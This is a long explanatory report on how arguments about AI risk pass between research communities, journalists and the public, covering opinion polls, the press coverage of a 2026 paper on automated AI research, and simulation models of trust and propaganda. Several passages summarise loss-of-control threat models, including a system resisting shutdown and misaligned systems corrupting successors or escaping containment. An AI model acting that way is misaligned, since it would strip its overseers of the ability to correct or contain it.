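# How arguments about AI risk travel between experts and the public, and what blocks or distorts them

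## Who argues about AI risk, and what it means for an argument to travel

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems, or the people who build and use them, will cause serious harm. The disputed harms range from a hiring program rejecting applicants because of their race to human extinction. The people who argue about these harms work in universities, AI companies, campaign organisations, newsrooms and governments, and most of their listeners cannot inspect the systems themselves. What those listeners believe depends heavily on which arguments reach them and how much the arguments have changed by then.

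Concern about AI risk predates the research field. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in a 1960 essay that machines, as they grew more efficient, might come to dominate people (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*). Until about 2015, people who took the risk seriously met mostly on small online forums such as LessWrong and read philosophy books, the best known being Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Machine learning researchers then began to discuss it at their own conferences, and *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal beginnings of both AI safety and AI ethics as research fields to the same years. The open letters of 2023, including one calling for a pause in training the largest systems, brought the argument to newspaper readers. Mass attention came in September 2026, after a researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned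 with a public warning about human extinction, which several prominent scientists then endorsed (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

### The groups

The *AI safety community* consists of researchers and advocates concerned mainly with loss of control over advanced AI, or with its catastrophic misuse. Many of them work on *existential risk*, the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The *AI ethics community* consists of researchers and advocates concerned mainly with bias, accountability and the harms of systems already in use. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) makes much the same distinction, and adds that researchers working on alignment (the problem of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend) sometimes count as a third camp.

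These labels are rough. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI Aren't Binary*, call the opposition of ethics to safety a false binary between overlapping groups. The term "AI safety" has no settled meaning either. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the simplest definition of AI safety research, any project that aims to reduce harm from AI, fits badly with how people in the field talk. That definition would include most of AI ethics. Safety engineers, who set safety requirements for autonomous systems and gather evidence that a given system meets them, also use the term. The University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020) treats them as a separate community from the researchers who worry about machines smarter than people, so a headline about what "AI safety experts" think could refer to either group.

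The safety and ethics communities also publish in different places. Ethics researchers have had two large peer-reviewed conferences, AIES and FAccT, since 2018. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) assembled 3,555 papers from the two fields for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*. They found no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to AI safety, and they gathered part of the safety literature from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, trace how the safety community's ideas spread through careers advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building this ecosystem outside universities, researchers escaped some of academia's problems and perhaps gave up some of its strengths.

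AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta argue about risk as companies, and their staff also argue as individuals, whose positions can differ from their employer's. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 authors, including the chief scientist of OpenAI, a co-founder of Anthropic and the chief scientific officer of Microsoft. According to a report in the Greek technology press, InfoCom's *Ερευνητές προειδοποιούν ότι η πρόοδος στην AI μπορεί να ξεπεράσει την ανθρώπινη* (2026), the company employees signed in a personal capacity, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta declined to comment on the paper. Sceptical researchers, most prominently Yann LeCun, accept that AI has faults but hold that talk of catastrophe overstates them.

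Campaigners use arguments about AI risk to press for action. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a letter calling for a prohibition on "superintelligence", meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly every mental task. BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call* reported over 1,500 signatures, including those of the right-wing commentator Steve Bannon, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. Journalists decide which of these claims most people hear.

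Officials listen and also pay. The forum post *A genealogy of AI safety* puts the year in which government money overtook philanthropy in the field at around 2023. They speak as well: President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that the United States would reject any globalist scheme to control AI, as InfoCom reported. The public mostly hears an argument last, and it need not want what the campaigners want. Americans favoured slowing AI development but not stopping it in a September 2026 poll, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*

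### The main arguments

The argument about *loss of control* starts from the difficulty of writing down everything people care about as a goal for a machine. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, it cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. A far more capable system with a slightly wrong goal might succeed in resisting correction.

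The *misuse* argument assumes only that a person with bad intentions has a capable tool, not that the AI itself goes out of control. Chan and colleagues point out that AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while somebody has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. Bill Gates has said that AI is powerful enough to cause an event that kills a billion people, according to 김 (2026), *빌 게이츠 "AI로 10억명 사망할 수도"…석학들도 '인류 멸망' 경고*, in the South Korean daily Seoul Shinmun.

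People who argue from *present harms* say that AI systems already treat people unfairly, that the companies responsible rarely answer for it, and that researchers have documented the damage rather than forecast it. Many also make what this report calls the *distraction claim*, that talk of existential risk draws attention or resources away from those harms.

The argument about *concentration of power* is that whoever controls the most advanced AI systems could become too powerful to restrain. Courts, legislatures and rival states can restrain a powerful actor only while that actor cannot vastly out-think them. A government that automates its own work also needs fewer people to cooperate, which removes one of the older obstacles to a seizure of power.

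The last view is that the danger is *exaggerated*. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reconstructs LeCun's case for this view from a podcast interview. He argues that an AI that tries to manipulate people will have to get past their own AI assistants, which will work like spam filters. He also argues that countermeasures have followed every earlier technological breakthrough, and that advances in AI spread through the industry too quickly for any one actor to keep a decisive lead.

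### Arguments and testimony

In this report, an *argument* is a claim given with reasons that a listener can check. *Testimony* is a claim that a listener accepts or rejects based on the standing of the person who makes it. Suppose a mechanic tells a driver that her car needs new brake pads. If he takes off the wheel, measures the pad at two millimetres and shows her the three-millimetre minimum in the manual, he has given an argument. If he says only that he has done this job for thirty years, he has given testimony. The mechanic earns money from the repair either way, which is a fair reason to doubt his word but doesn't affect the measurement.

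Few real cases are this simple, because the driver still has to trust the manual. Arguments about AI depend even more on trust, because companies hold much of the evidence. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) also cites the study by Ahmed and colleagues as finding that members of the safety community rely heavily on trust and reputation. Speakers also leave out parts of their arguments. Koçak and colleagues traced 1,943 conclusions from Lex Fridman's interview podcast back to their premises. The median chain had five premises, and in 76% of cases the speaker had left at least one unstated. So even a listener who hears all of a long interview may have to fill in a premise, and may choose a different one from the speaker's.

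### Reach, transmission, uptake and agreement

When people say that a warning about AI has "got through", they may mean any of four things. *Reach* is the number of people who see or hear a message, or the number of views it gets. *Transmission* means that the listener receives the reasons and could repeat them. *Uptake* means that the argument changes what the listener believes or does. *Agreement* means that the listener shares the speaker's conclusion, for whatever reason.

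Any of them can occur without the others. A sceptic may be able to recite the argument that humans could lose control of AI and still reject it, which is transmission without agreement. A voter who has distrusted technology companies for years may agree with a warning before hearing it. Uptake can even be negative, when a poor argument makes its hearer less likely to accept the conclusion.

Polls usually measure reach and agreement. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 American adults that closed on 20 September 2026, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 55% said slower development would be a good thing (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). The survey doesn't show how many of the 55% could give a reason, or how many had thought otherwise in August. Comparing results over several years helps only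 a little. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern about AI causing the end of humanity rose among American liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026 and hardly moved among conservatives (45%, then 44%). Liberals may have changed their minds because of an argument, the news, or their opinion of the people who run AI companies.

People who agree that AI is a risk may also have different arguments in mind. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a threat to human survival. But the computer scientist Brian O'Neill, commenting for the university, said that Americans worried much more about people using AI to harm others. That worry is about misuse, so a campaigner would be wrong to count those respondents as persuaded by the argument about loss of control.

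### An illustration: one argument from paper to headline

The paper by Chan and colleagues, published on 28 September 2026, contains a compact argument about loss of control. Its fate over two days makes a useful illustration, though a handful of texts cannot show how coverage usually goes. The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems are taking over a growing share of the research that produces new AI systems.
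2. Progress could therefore speed up sharply, in an "intelligence explosion", if the gains outrun four frictions: diminishing returns to research, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and slow processes such as training runs of three months or more.
3. People who do less of the research lose the chance, and the skill, to notice and fix faults, and nobody yet knows how to use AI reliably to supervise AI.
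4. Systems with the wrong goals could then corrupt their successors or break out of the environments meant to contain them.
5. Such a loss of control could lead, at the extreme, to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity.

The authors call the evidence on the frictions preliminary and in places mixed. They also allow that AI might speed up safety research.

GovAI, the research organisation where Chan works, published a summary for policymakers the same day, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* It mentions diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks but omits computing power, data and slow processes. Its sentence on the evidence comes almost word for word from the paper, but shortens "preliminary and sometimes mixed" to "preliminary". The summary also leaves out the corruption of successor systems, the chance that AI will help with safety, and the word "extinction".

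In the Axios article *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) attributed to the paper the claim that self-improving models "will create" an intelligence explosion, but the paper's word is "could". Later in the article he corrected this impression with a "reality check" that named all four kinds of constraint and called the explosion far from certain. He left out the step about people losing the skill to supervise, so his readers got an argument about speed. The story's doubts about control came from a separate Axios report on misbehaving models.

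Two days after the paper was published, the Seoul Shinmun ran a story by 최 (2026) under the headline *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…"지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망"* (roughly, "The age of AI developing AI… 'in an intelligence explosion, human extinction'"). The story's opening sentence keeps the paper's qualification that extinction is the extreme case. The headline leaves out the frictions that might prevent an explosion, and both of the steps that lead from an explosion to extinction: people lose the ability to supervise, and systems with the wrong goals corrupt their successors or break out. It also puts the result in quotation marks, which attributes it to the scholars.

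Some coverage avoided this. Stan's (2026) headline at The Next Web, *The window for action may close*, kept the paper's "may". A day before the extinction headline, in the same Korean newspaper, 김 had told readers that the paper did not present the explosion as certain, and had distinguished its concern from Gates's worry about misuse. But someone who saw only the extinction headline, or only the heading "AI pioneers warn" above the Axios story, received testimony, and could assess only whether to believe the people who gave the warning.

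### Three questions

How well arguments about AI risk travel comes down to three questions, and no single kind of evidence settles any of them.

*Do the groups that need to hear one another share venues?* A *venue* is a place with its own rules of entry where people present arguments and others can answer them, such as a conference, forum, report or programme. Researchers can use publication records to measure *homophily*, the share of ties in a network that join members of the same group, and to identify *brokers*, the people or papers that connect two groups. These records are much less useful for explaining why a gap between groups exists. Members of an *echo chamber* have learned to distrust outsiders, while members of other groups simply never hear them. A joint conference would probably help the second kind of group far more than the first. Researchers can use formal models to work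 out what each condition would lead to, but somebody then has to test the models' assumptions about trust. Debate transcripts and news archives record which reasons speakers and reporters passed on when groups did meet.

*Source discounting* means giving a claim less weight because of who makes it or what the speaker stands to gain. The driver can reasonably discount the mechanic's word this way, but it is a mistake to discount his measurement. In disputes over AI, people usually suspect *regulatory capture*, in which regulation is shaped to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. On this view, companies play up the risk of catastrophe to obtain rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Financial records and internal documents can show what a speaker stood to gain, but not whether the claim is true. Surveys can measure how widespread the distrust is. To learn whether distrust changes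 what people accept, researchers need experiments in which different speakers make the same argument, and such experiments are usually short and somewhat artificial.

*Misinformation* is a false or misleading claim in circulation, whether or not anyone means to deceive. It may make sound arguments harder to defend. An exaggerated warning is easy to criticize, and a critic who refutes "an intelligence explosion means extinction" may leave an audience thinking that he has answered Chan and colleagues, who never claimed it. Documented errors can show that a false claim circulated and who corrected it, but they seldom show whether anyone gave up a sound argument as a result. A closely traced case can at least establish the order of the claim, the correction and the reactions in a single episode.

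## Formal models of how trust and selection affect the spread of an argument

Philosophers and economists study how beliefs spread by simulating communities on a computer. A modeller decides what evidence the members can get, who hears from whom and how much they trust one another, then runs the simulation many times to see what they come to believe. In a real dispute about AI, it is hard to separate the effects of dishonesty, confusion and self-interest. When a modeller removes all three from a simulation, the community often still fails to agree.

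### Learning from other people's results

Most of this work descends from a model that the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published in 1998. Kevin Zollman brought it into the philosophy of science in 2007, with *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. Picture a community of doctors who must choose between an old treatment and a new one. They all know that the old treatment works half the time. They also know that the new one works either 60% or 40% of the time, but not which. (It is in fact 60%.) Each doctor starts with a random *credence*, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, that the new treatment is better. Every round then has three steps:

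1. Doctors with a credence above 0.5 try the new treatment a fixed number of times. The others use the old one, which teaches nobody anything.
2. All of them report their results to their neighbours in the network.
3. Each doctor revises her credence by Bayes' rule, using her own results and her neighbours'.

Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on a claim by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Seven successes in ten trials are about five times more likely at a 60% success rate than at 40%, so a doctor with a credence of 0.6 in the higher rate moves to 0.88.

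The community usually settles on the better treatment, but a run of unlucky early results can push everyone's confidence in the new treatment below 0.5. Nobody then tries it, so no new evidence arrives and the mistake becomes permanent. Zollman found that in some contexts a community was more reliable when its members knew less about their colleagues' results, since a misleading result then reached fewer people. Such a community also took longer to settle on a treatment.

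*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, by Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, showed that limiting contact between researchers helps in the model only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, small experiments or little difference between the options. So the benefit is not a good reason to keep AI safety and AI ethics researchers apart. But more contact doesn't always help in these models either. Ferrari, Lammers and Wenmackers (2025) found in *How the Structure of Scientific Communities Could Affect the Public Uptake* that when agents were unbiased, a highly connected network of scientists made the public less likely to favour the correct theory. Zollman's (2025) review of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, concludes that there is no single answer to whether more contact helps.

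The doctors in this model at least share their results. People who hear only one another's conclusions are worse off, as Zollman illustrates with a bag of red and blue marbles. Several people each draw three marbles in private, then take turns announcing which colour they think is more common in the bag. The fourth person has drawn two blue and one red, but has heard three people say "red". She can infer that the first speaker drew at least two reds, so their six marbles together are either evenly split or four red and two blue. The third speaker's announcement adds almost nothing, because he would have said "red" whatever he drew. The fourth person therefore says "red", and so does everyone after her, even if the bag is mostly blue.

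When experimenters pay volunteers to play this game, the groups largely waste information, as the theory predicts. Some players ignore the crowd and announce their own draw, which gives later players new information. An open letter about AI risk may work similarly. If later signatories join because earlier ones did, a thousand names could carry little more information than the first few.

### When trust falls with disagreement

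In the basic model, everyone believes everyone else's data. O'Connor and Weatherall (2017), in *Scientific Polarization*, dropped that assumption. Their example was the dispute over chronic Lyme disease, in which doctors on both sides want to help the same patients and read the same studies. One side regards its opponents as quacks, the other suspects its opponents of serving industry, and each discounts the other's evidence.

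Suppose that Ian reports some evidence, E, to Jill, who isn't sure that he gathered it properly. She revises her belief in a hypothesis, H, by Jeffrey's rule, a version of Bayes' rule for uncertain evidence:

P_f(H) = P_i(H | E) · P_f(E) + P_i(H | not E) · P_f(not E)

The subscripts *i* and *f* mark her initial and final beliefs. Jill works out what she would believe if E were certain, and what she would believe if E were certainly false, then averages the two according to how likely she now thinks E is. That likelihood depends on how far apart she and Ian already are:

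P_f(E) = 1 − min(1, d·m) · (1 − P_i(E))

Here *d* is the distance between their credences, and *m* sets how fast distrust grows with distance. If they agree exactly, Jill treats his report as certain. Once d·m reaches 1, his report no longer changes the probability she gives E.

With m = 2, suppose Ian starts at 0.6 and Jill at 0.3. Ian gets seven successes in ten and moves to 0.88. If Jill trusted him completely, she would move to 0.68, but she thinks his report has only a 0.46 probability of being accurate, so she moves to 0.45. Both are now closer to the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 0.30 to 0.43, so Jill will trust Ian's next result even less.

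The disagreement can become permanent even though every member sees every result and nobody lies. This happens when some members are almost certain of the truth (above 0.99) and all the others are sceptics who ignore them because their own beliefs are too far away. With m = 2, anyone at 0.49 or below ignores them. With m = 1.1, only people below about 0.08 do. At m = 1 there is no lasting split, but agreement takes two or three times as long as with full trust. Across all the settings O'Connor and Weatherall used, half of the runs ended in a split, 40% in agreement on the truth and 10% in agreement on the falsehood. They warn against taking those percentages too seriously, because they depend on the settings.

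They also tried a harsher rule, under which a very distant Jill takes Ian's report as evidence that E did *not* happen. The sceptics then fell below 0.01, and more of the community usually ended up wrong.

How much of this applies to AI depends on whether people ever completely stop listening to those they disagree with. O'Connor and Weatherall got lasting splits from several formulas for trust, but only if speakers lost all influence once their beliefs were far enough from the listener's. If even the most distant speaker keeps a little influence, the two sides eventually converge, though this can take so long that in practice it hardly differs from a lasting split. People's own access to evidence matters too. In an earlier model by Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause, every member feels some direct pull towards the truth, and all of them eventually reach it. Most people who hear arguments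 about AI cannot test the systems for themselves, so they probably resemble Jill more than Hegselmann and Krause's truth-seekers.

*Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018) extends the distrust rule to people with beliefs about several unrelated questions. A speaker can then lose a listener's trust on one subject by disagreeing with her about another. A technical question can become politicised this way. If a warning about AI comes mainly from people conservatives already distrust on taxes or climate, conservatives may discount it before considering its content.

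### Discounting the speaker

Listeners also distrust speakers they suspect of having a motive. The arithmetic is much the same, and an example with invented numbers shows how it works.

A listener thinks a claim about AI has a 10% chance of being true. An honest speaker would assert it with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.1 if it were false. The speaker asserts it, and Bayes' rule gives:

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5

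Now suppose the listener thinks there is an 80% chance that this speaker would make the claim regardless, perhaps because his company would profit if people believed it. The probability that he asserts it if it is true becomes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.98. If it is false, the probability is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.82. These numbers are so close together that the assertion is almost worthless as evidence:

(0.1 × 0.98) / (0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.82) ≈ 0.117

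Her belief has risen from 10% to only about 11.7%. Other levels of suspicion give these results:

| Chance that the speaker would make the claim regardless | Listener's belief afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 20% | 27% |
| 50% | 16% |
| 80% | 11.7% |
| 100% | 10% |

The first increase in suspicion reduces the speaker's influence the most. If the listener sees a 20% chance of an ulterior motive, the speaker's effect falls by more than half, so an accuser can be effective without proving anything. The discount is rational, because a statement that someone would make whether or not it was true is not evidence. But it can't justify a belief below the 10% the listener started with. For that, the listener would have to think the speaker more likely to make the claim when it is false.

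The direction of the motive also matters. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the speaker would *deny* the claim whether or not it was true, because the truth would hurt his business. If he asserts it, he must be speaking honestly, and the listener's belief rises to the full 50%. An executive's warning about his own product is therefore either nearly worthless or unusually strong evidence, depending on whether the listener thinks fear of AI helps or harms the company. Listeners who agree about the executive's character can still disagree about whether that fear helps him.

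Distrust of the speaker doesn't affect how a listener should treat a premise she has checked. In Jeffrey's rule, Jill's distrust of Ian enters only through P_f(E), her belief that the evidence is real. If she repeats his experiment and gets the same result, P_f(E) becomes 1 and her distrust no longer matters. Similarly, suppose a speaker points to a fact that is nine times as likely if his claim is true as if it is false. If the listener confirms the fact, she should raise her belief in the claim from 10% to 50%, whatever his motives are. This is why the driver in the earlier example can distrust the mechanic and still accept his measurement.

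Most arguments about AI mix premises a listener can check with claims she has to take on trust. She would be right to discount the claims she can't check, but if she rejects the whole argument because the speaker has a stake in it, she also loses the premises she could have checked.

### Misleading people with true findings

Checking a premise does not reveal what the speaker left out. In 1954, the American tobacco industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that stressed research favourable to the industry. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, used the learning model to test whether this tactic could fool rational people. They added policymakers, who start out sceptical of the better option, run no experiments and hear from a limited number of scientists. They also added a propagandist,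 who sees every scientist's results and, without inventing any, forwards only those that favour the worse option.

Small experiments produce many misleading results that the propagandist can share. If the better option works 55% of the time and each experiment has ten trials, about 26% of honest experiments will produce fewer than five successes. Twenty scientists will therefore produce about five misleading results per round. Suppose a policymaker with a credence of 25% that this option is better hears from two scientists who each had six successes, and from the propagandist, who forwards five results with four successes each. Her credence falls to 9%. If she had seen all twenty results from an average round, it would have risen to about 95%.

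Under many settings, the simulated scientists became nearly certain of the true claim while the policymakers became nearly certain of the false one. Policymakers were better protected when they listened to more scientists and when experiments were larger, because larger experiments were less often wrong by chance. Adding scientists to the field without having policymakers listen to more of them often made things worse, since the propagandist had more results to choose from. Part of his influence came from policymakers counting the same result twice, once from the scientist and once from him. In a version of the model that prevented this, his influence shrank but did not disappear.

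In Weatherall and colleagues' model, scientists and a propagandist push a policymaker's belief in opposite directions. In an average round, the scientists multiply the belief by a number above 1 and the propagandist multiplies it by a number below 1. If the product of the two numbers is below 1, each extra round of scientific debate moves the policymaker further from the truth on average. A long debate may therefore mislead the public even as it helps the experts.

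A journalist who doesn't mean to mislead can have a similar but weaker effect. In another version of the model, a journalist replaces the propagandist and reports one result from each side in every round. The policymakers still moved towards the truth, but more slowly than when the journalist reported everything, and often more slowly than when he picked two results at random. Balancing the reports did not improve their beliefs in any setting. However, the model has a correct answer built in, and most of the scientists' results point towards it. Where expert opinion really is divided, reporting both sides may be accurate.

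The tobacco industry also supported good research on other dangers, including the work of Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. His findings were important, and they also helped the industry blame lung cancer on something other than cigarettes. Critics who make the distraction claim about AI similarly argue that a company need not dispute the harms of its current products if it can get people to talk about a different danger. The tobacco case shows that this can happen, but it gives no reason to think Hueper was wrong about asbestos. Likewise, even a correct distraction claim about AI is not evidence about whether the other danger is real.

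### Who is left to agree

Propagandists and journalists select the evidence, but an argument's listeners are also self-selected. The economist Philip Trammell described this self-selection in a blog post, *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?*, with the case for AI safety research as one of his examples. Noosphere89 (2025) reposted its central passage on LessWrong under the same title.

Suppose 1,000 people read an introduction to the case for existential risk from AI. It persuades 100 of them, and only those 100 read the longer books and papers. Even if this further reading is worthless and changes nobody's mind, everyone who has "engaged with the arguments" will agree with them. If the reading is so bad that ten people give up the belief, 90% will still agree. Believers can truthfully say that almost everyone who studies the question ends up sharing their view, but an outsider learns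 practically nothing from this about whether the view is correct.

Trammell's version has several rounds. Each person perceives an argument's true strength plus a random error, so some people will find even a weak argument compelling. Those who do not can leave. The rest raise further objections, hear the replies, and again leave or stay. Trammell thinks most people chosen at random would not be persuaded if they had to sit through all the rounds.

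Long arguments make the effect worse. The arguments that Koçak and colleagues traced in podcast interviews had a median of five premises. If 80% of listeners accept each of five premises, and doubts about different premises are independent, only 33% will accept the whole argument. The other 67% each reject at least one premise that 80% of listeners accept, so every sceptic appears to believers to have made an obvious mistake.

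Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, sort sceptics' objections by the type of mistaken thinking they see in each. One objection is that a catastrophe requires a long series of conditions, any of which might fail. They call this incorrect, arguing that AI already does harm and grows more dangerous as it becomes more complex. That may be a fair reply to someone who denies all danger, but the objection is about the probability that every condition is met, and showing that AI is already harmful doesn't settle that.

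In the comments on Noosphere89's post, a reader called Raemon described a different experience. He had doubted the case for AI risk, but grew more convinced as he read its critics over four years, because they seemed not to understand the main points. Noosphere89 accepted that bad criticism is some evidence but thought the selection effect limits how much anyone can learn from it. Both views are reasonable, and the strength of that evidence probably depends on the kind of mistake the critic makes. Anyone can check whether a critic has attributed to an author something he never wrote. But a critic who merely finds a premise implausible will look wrong to everyone who stayed, since they stayed because they found it plausible.

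Noosphere89 also quoted tweets by a user called 1a3orn, who compared the process to an advance-fee scam, in which an absurd opening letter drives away everyone who might cause trouble later. Even if nobody intends it, a movement that makes crude claims in public may hear fewer good objections to its careful ones, because the people who would have made those objections have already left.

The disbelief of the 900 people who left after the introduction isn't evidence against the later arguments either, because those people never saw them. Noosphere89 adds that when a few people in a field are far more capable than the rest, outsiders will find it very hard to tell a small group that is right from one that has fooled itself.

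The audience at a public event on AI risk can be unrepresentative of the public. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 96% of attendees who answered both questionnaires at a Harvard event agreed afterwards, at least to some degree, that AI risk should be a global priority. The paper's comparison figures are 70% in a national poll and about 40% in a survey of Harvard undergraduates. The audience leaned towards agreement before anyone spoke, so the 96% is weak evidence of the arguments' effect. The change during the event is better evidence, although it too comes only from people who chose to attend. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% became more concerned and nobody became less so, while the few experts seem to have moved the other way.

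### Not hearing, not believing and not taking part

In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes echo chambers, whose members have learned to distrust outsiders, from *epistemic bubbles*, whose members merely do not hear them. Introducing the missing arguments bursts a bubble but can strengthen an echo chamber, because its leaders have told members to expect hostile outsiders and the arguments seem to confirm that warning.

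In these models, a bubble is a missing link in the network, and an echo chamber is a link along which no trust flows. O'Connor and Weatherall gave every member access to everyone's data, so the splits in their simulations cannot be bubbles. They aren't quite Nguyen's echo chambers either, because the distrust grew out of ordinary disagreement and wasn't taught. A joint conference would remedy a bubble by supplying the missing link, but for the Lyme dispute O'Connor and Weatherall suggest independent researchers whose views lie between the two camps and whom both might trust to review the evidence.

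People may also stay out of a discussion altogether. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) lists impaired discussion of existential safety as one of four hazardous social conditions that could lead to a catastrophe, alongside unsafe development races, the economic displacement of humans and human enfeeblement. Critch and Krueger also observe that existential risk from AI first became popular as a science-fiction trope, and that news reports which lean on such stories deter some academics. If those academics are mostly the cautious and sceptical ones, sensational coverage has the same effect as Trammell's first round. It leaves the field to people who already found the idea plausible, and their agreement then looks more impressive than it should.

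### Testing the models

None of the papers discussed here fits a model to data on AI debates. O'Connor and Weatherall claim only to show how a dispute like the one over Lyme disease could arise in principle. Weatherall and colleagues can make a stronger claim about tobacco because historians had already documented what the industry did.

Zollman explains that researchers can test a model's assumptions or its predictions, and that a model can pass one test and fail the other. In one class of models, people repeatedly average their opinions with those of their neighbours. Two experiments confirmed the prediction that the group's final estimate leans towards the first guesses of its best-connected members. Another experiment contradicted the same theory, because a sparser network produced more accurate estimates than one in which everyone heard everyone else. To test the distrust model, experimenters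 could measure *m* by giving the same evidence about AI to people whose views differ from the speaker's by different amounts, and seeing whether people stop responding beyond a certain distance.

The learning models also assume that people can try something many times and count the successes. This suits some arguments about present harms quite well, since researchers can compare the thousands of decisions a hiring program makes. But nobody can run repeated trials of a loss of control over advanced AI, and people who argue about it mostly exchange reasons. A model by Daniel Singer and colleagues, which O'Connor and Weatherall describe, is closer to that situation. In it, members of a group share reasons for and against a conclusion and add them up. The group splits if members forget only the reasons that don't fit the conclusion they currently favour.

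## Research networks and the venues that could join them

In the simulations, the modeller decides who hears from whom. Connections between real researchers have to be found, and co-authorship is the easiest kind to find. Two people who write a paper together have almost certainly exchanged reasons. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses co-authorship to map the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. It concludes that over 80% of collaborations stay inside one field and that a handful of people connect the two. These results support a weaker claim than a deep split, though other researchers already cite them as proof of one.

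### Building the network

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers that twelve conferences published between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning and five cover language processing. The other three are AIES and FAccT, the two main ethics conferences, and SaTML, which covers secure and trustworthy machine learning. They filtered the papers in two steps:

1. They kept any paper that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, which left 11,831.
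2. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read each title and abstract and decide whether the main topic was safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

The second step was necessary because the keywords matched a lot of unrelated work. It seems to have worked well. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions, and one agreed with 109 of them and the other with 113.

Roytburg and Miller then scored each paper by dividing the number of safety keywords it matched by the number it matched from both lists. They classed papers with a score of 1 as "pure safety", those with a score of 0 as "pure ethics", and those in between as "mixed". There were 2,874 pure safety papers, 2,959 pure ethics papers and 609 mixed papers. They scored each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers together. They left out authors with only one paper, because the network would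 otherwise have been too sparse to analyse. Of the remaining 4,564 authors, 27% were pure safety, 22% pure ethics and 51% mixed.

About half of the researchers in the network (51%) had used the vocabulary of both fields, which is surprising if the fields are sealed off from each other. But the 51% can't be read as the share who really work in both, because papers and authors can easily count as mixed. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", so a fairness paper that describes a validation step can match both lists. And one mixed paper is enough to make an author mixed, even if their other nine are pure safety papers.

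### What the 83% measures

Roytburg and Miller found a homophily of 83.1% among authors: about five in six ties join members of the same group. For safety authors alone the figure was 73.5%, and for ethics authors alone 68.2%. It seems impossible for the whole to be higher than both of its parts, and the paper doesn't explain it. The explanation is probably in how they counted ties between the groups. Suppose there are 277 ties between safety authors, 214 between ethics authors and 100 across the divide:

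- Whole network: (277 + 214) / 591 = 83.1%
- Safety: 277 / (277 + 100) = 73.5%
- Ethics: 214 / (214 + 100) = 68.2%

Each of the 100 ties across the divide counts once in the whole network, but it counts against both groups when each is measured separately. The same calculation reproduces the paper's other homophily figures. It also changes what counts as a high figure, because if two equal-sized groups formed ties at random, homophily would be 50% for the whole network but only 33% for each group.

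This arithmetic works only if every author is assigned to one side or the other. Roytburg and Miller must therefore have assigned the mixed authors to a side, presumably according to which field's keywords they matched more often. Leaving out the mixed authors would have removed every tie across the divide and made homophily 100%, because someone who has written only pure safety papers can't share a paper with someone who has written only pure ethics papers. The paper's statement that four in five collaborations join people "exclusively focused" on one field therefore can't be right. The figure means that people who lean towards one field mostly write with people who lean the same way.

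The method itself produces part of even this result, because the same papers determine both an author's label and her ties. Suppose that nobody prefers colleagues from their own field, and that a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics. Every author writes three papers and is labeled by the topic of the majority. Two authors chosen at random will have the same label 50% of the time. But two who wrote one of their three papers together will match 62.5% of the time, and two who wrote two papers together will match 75% of the time.

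Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among the authors, but shuffling breaks the link between an author's label and her papers, so it can't detect this problem. They could have labelled each author using only the papers she wrote without the co-author in question. Researchers in the two fields probably do prefer their own side, but less strongly than a comparison of 83% with 50% suggests.

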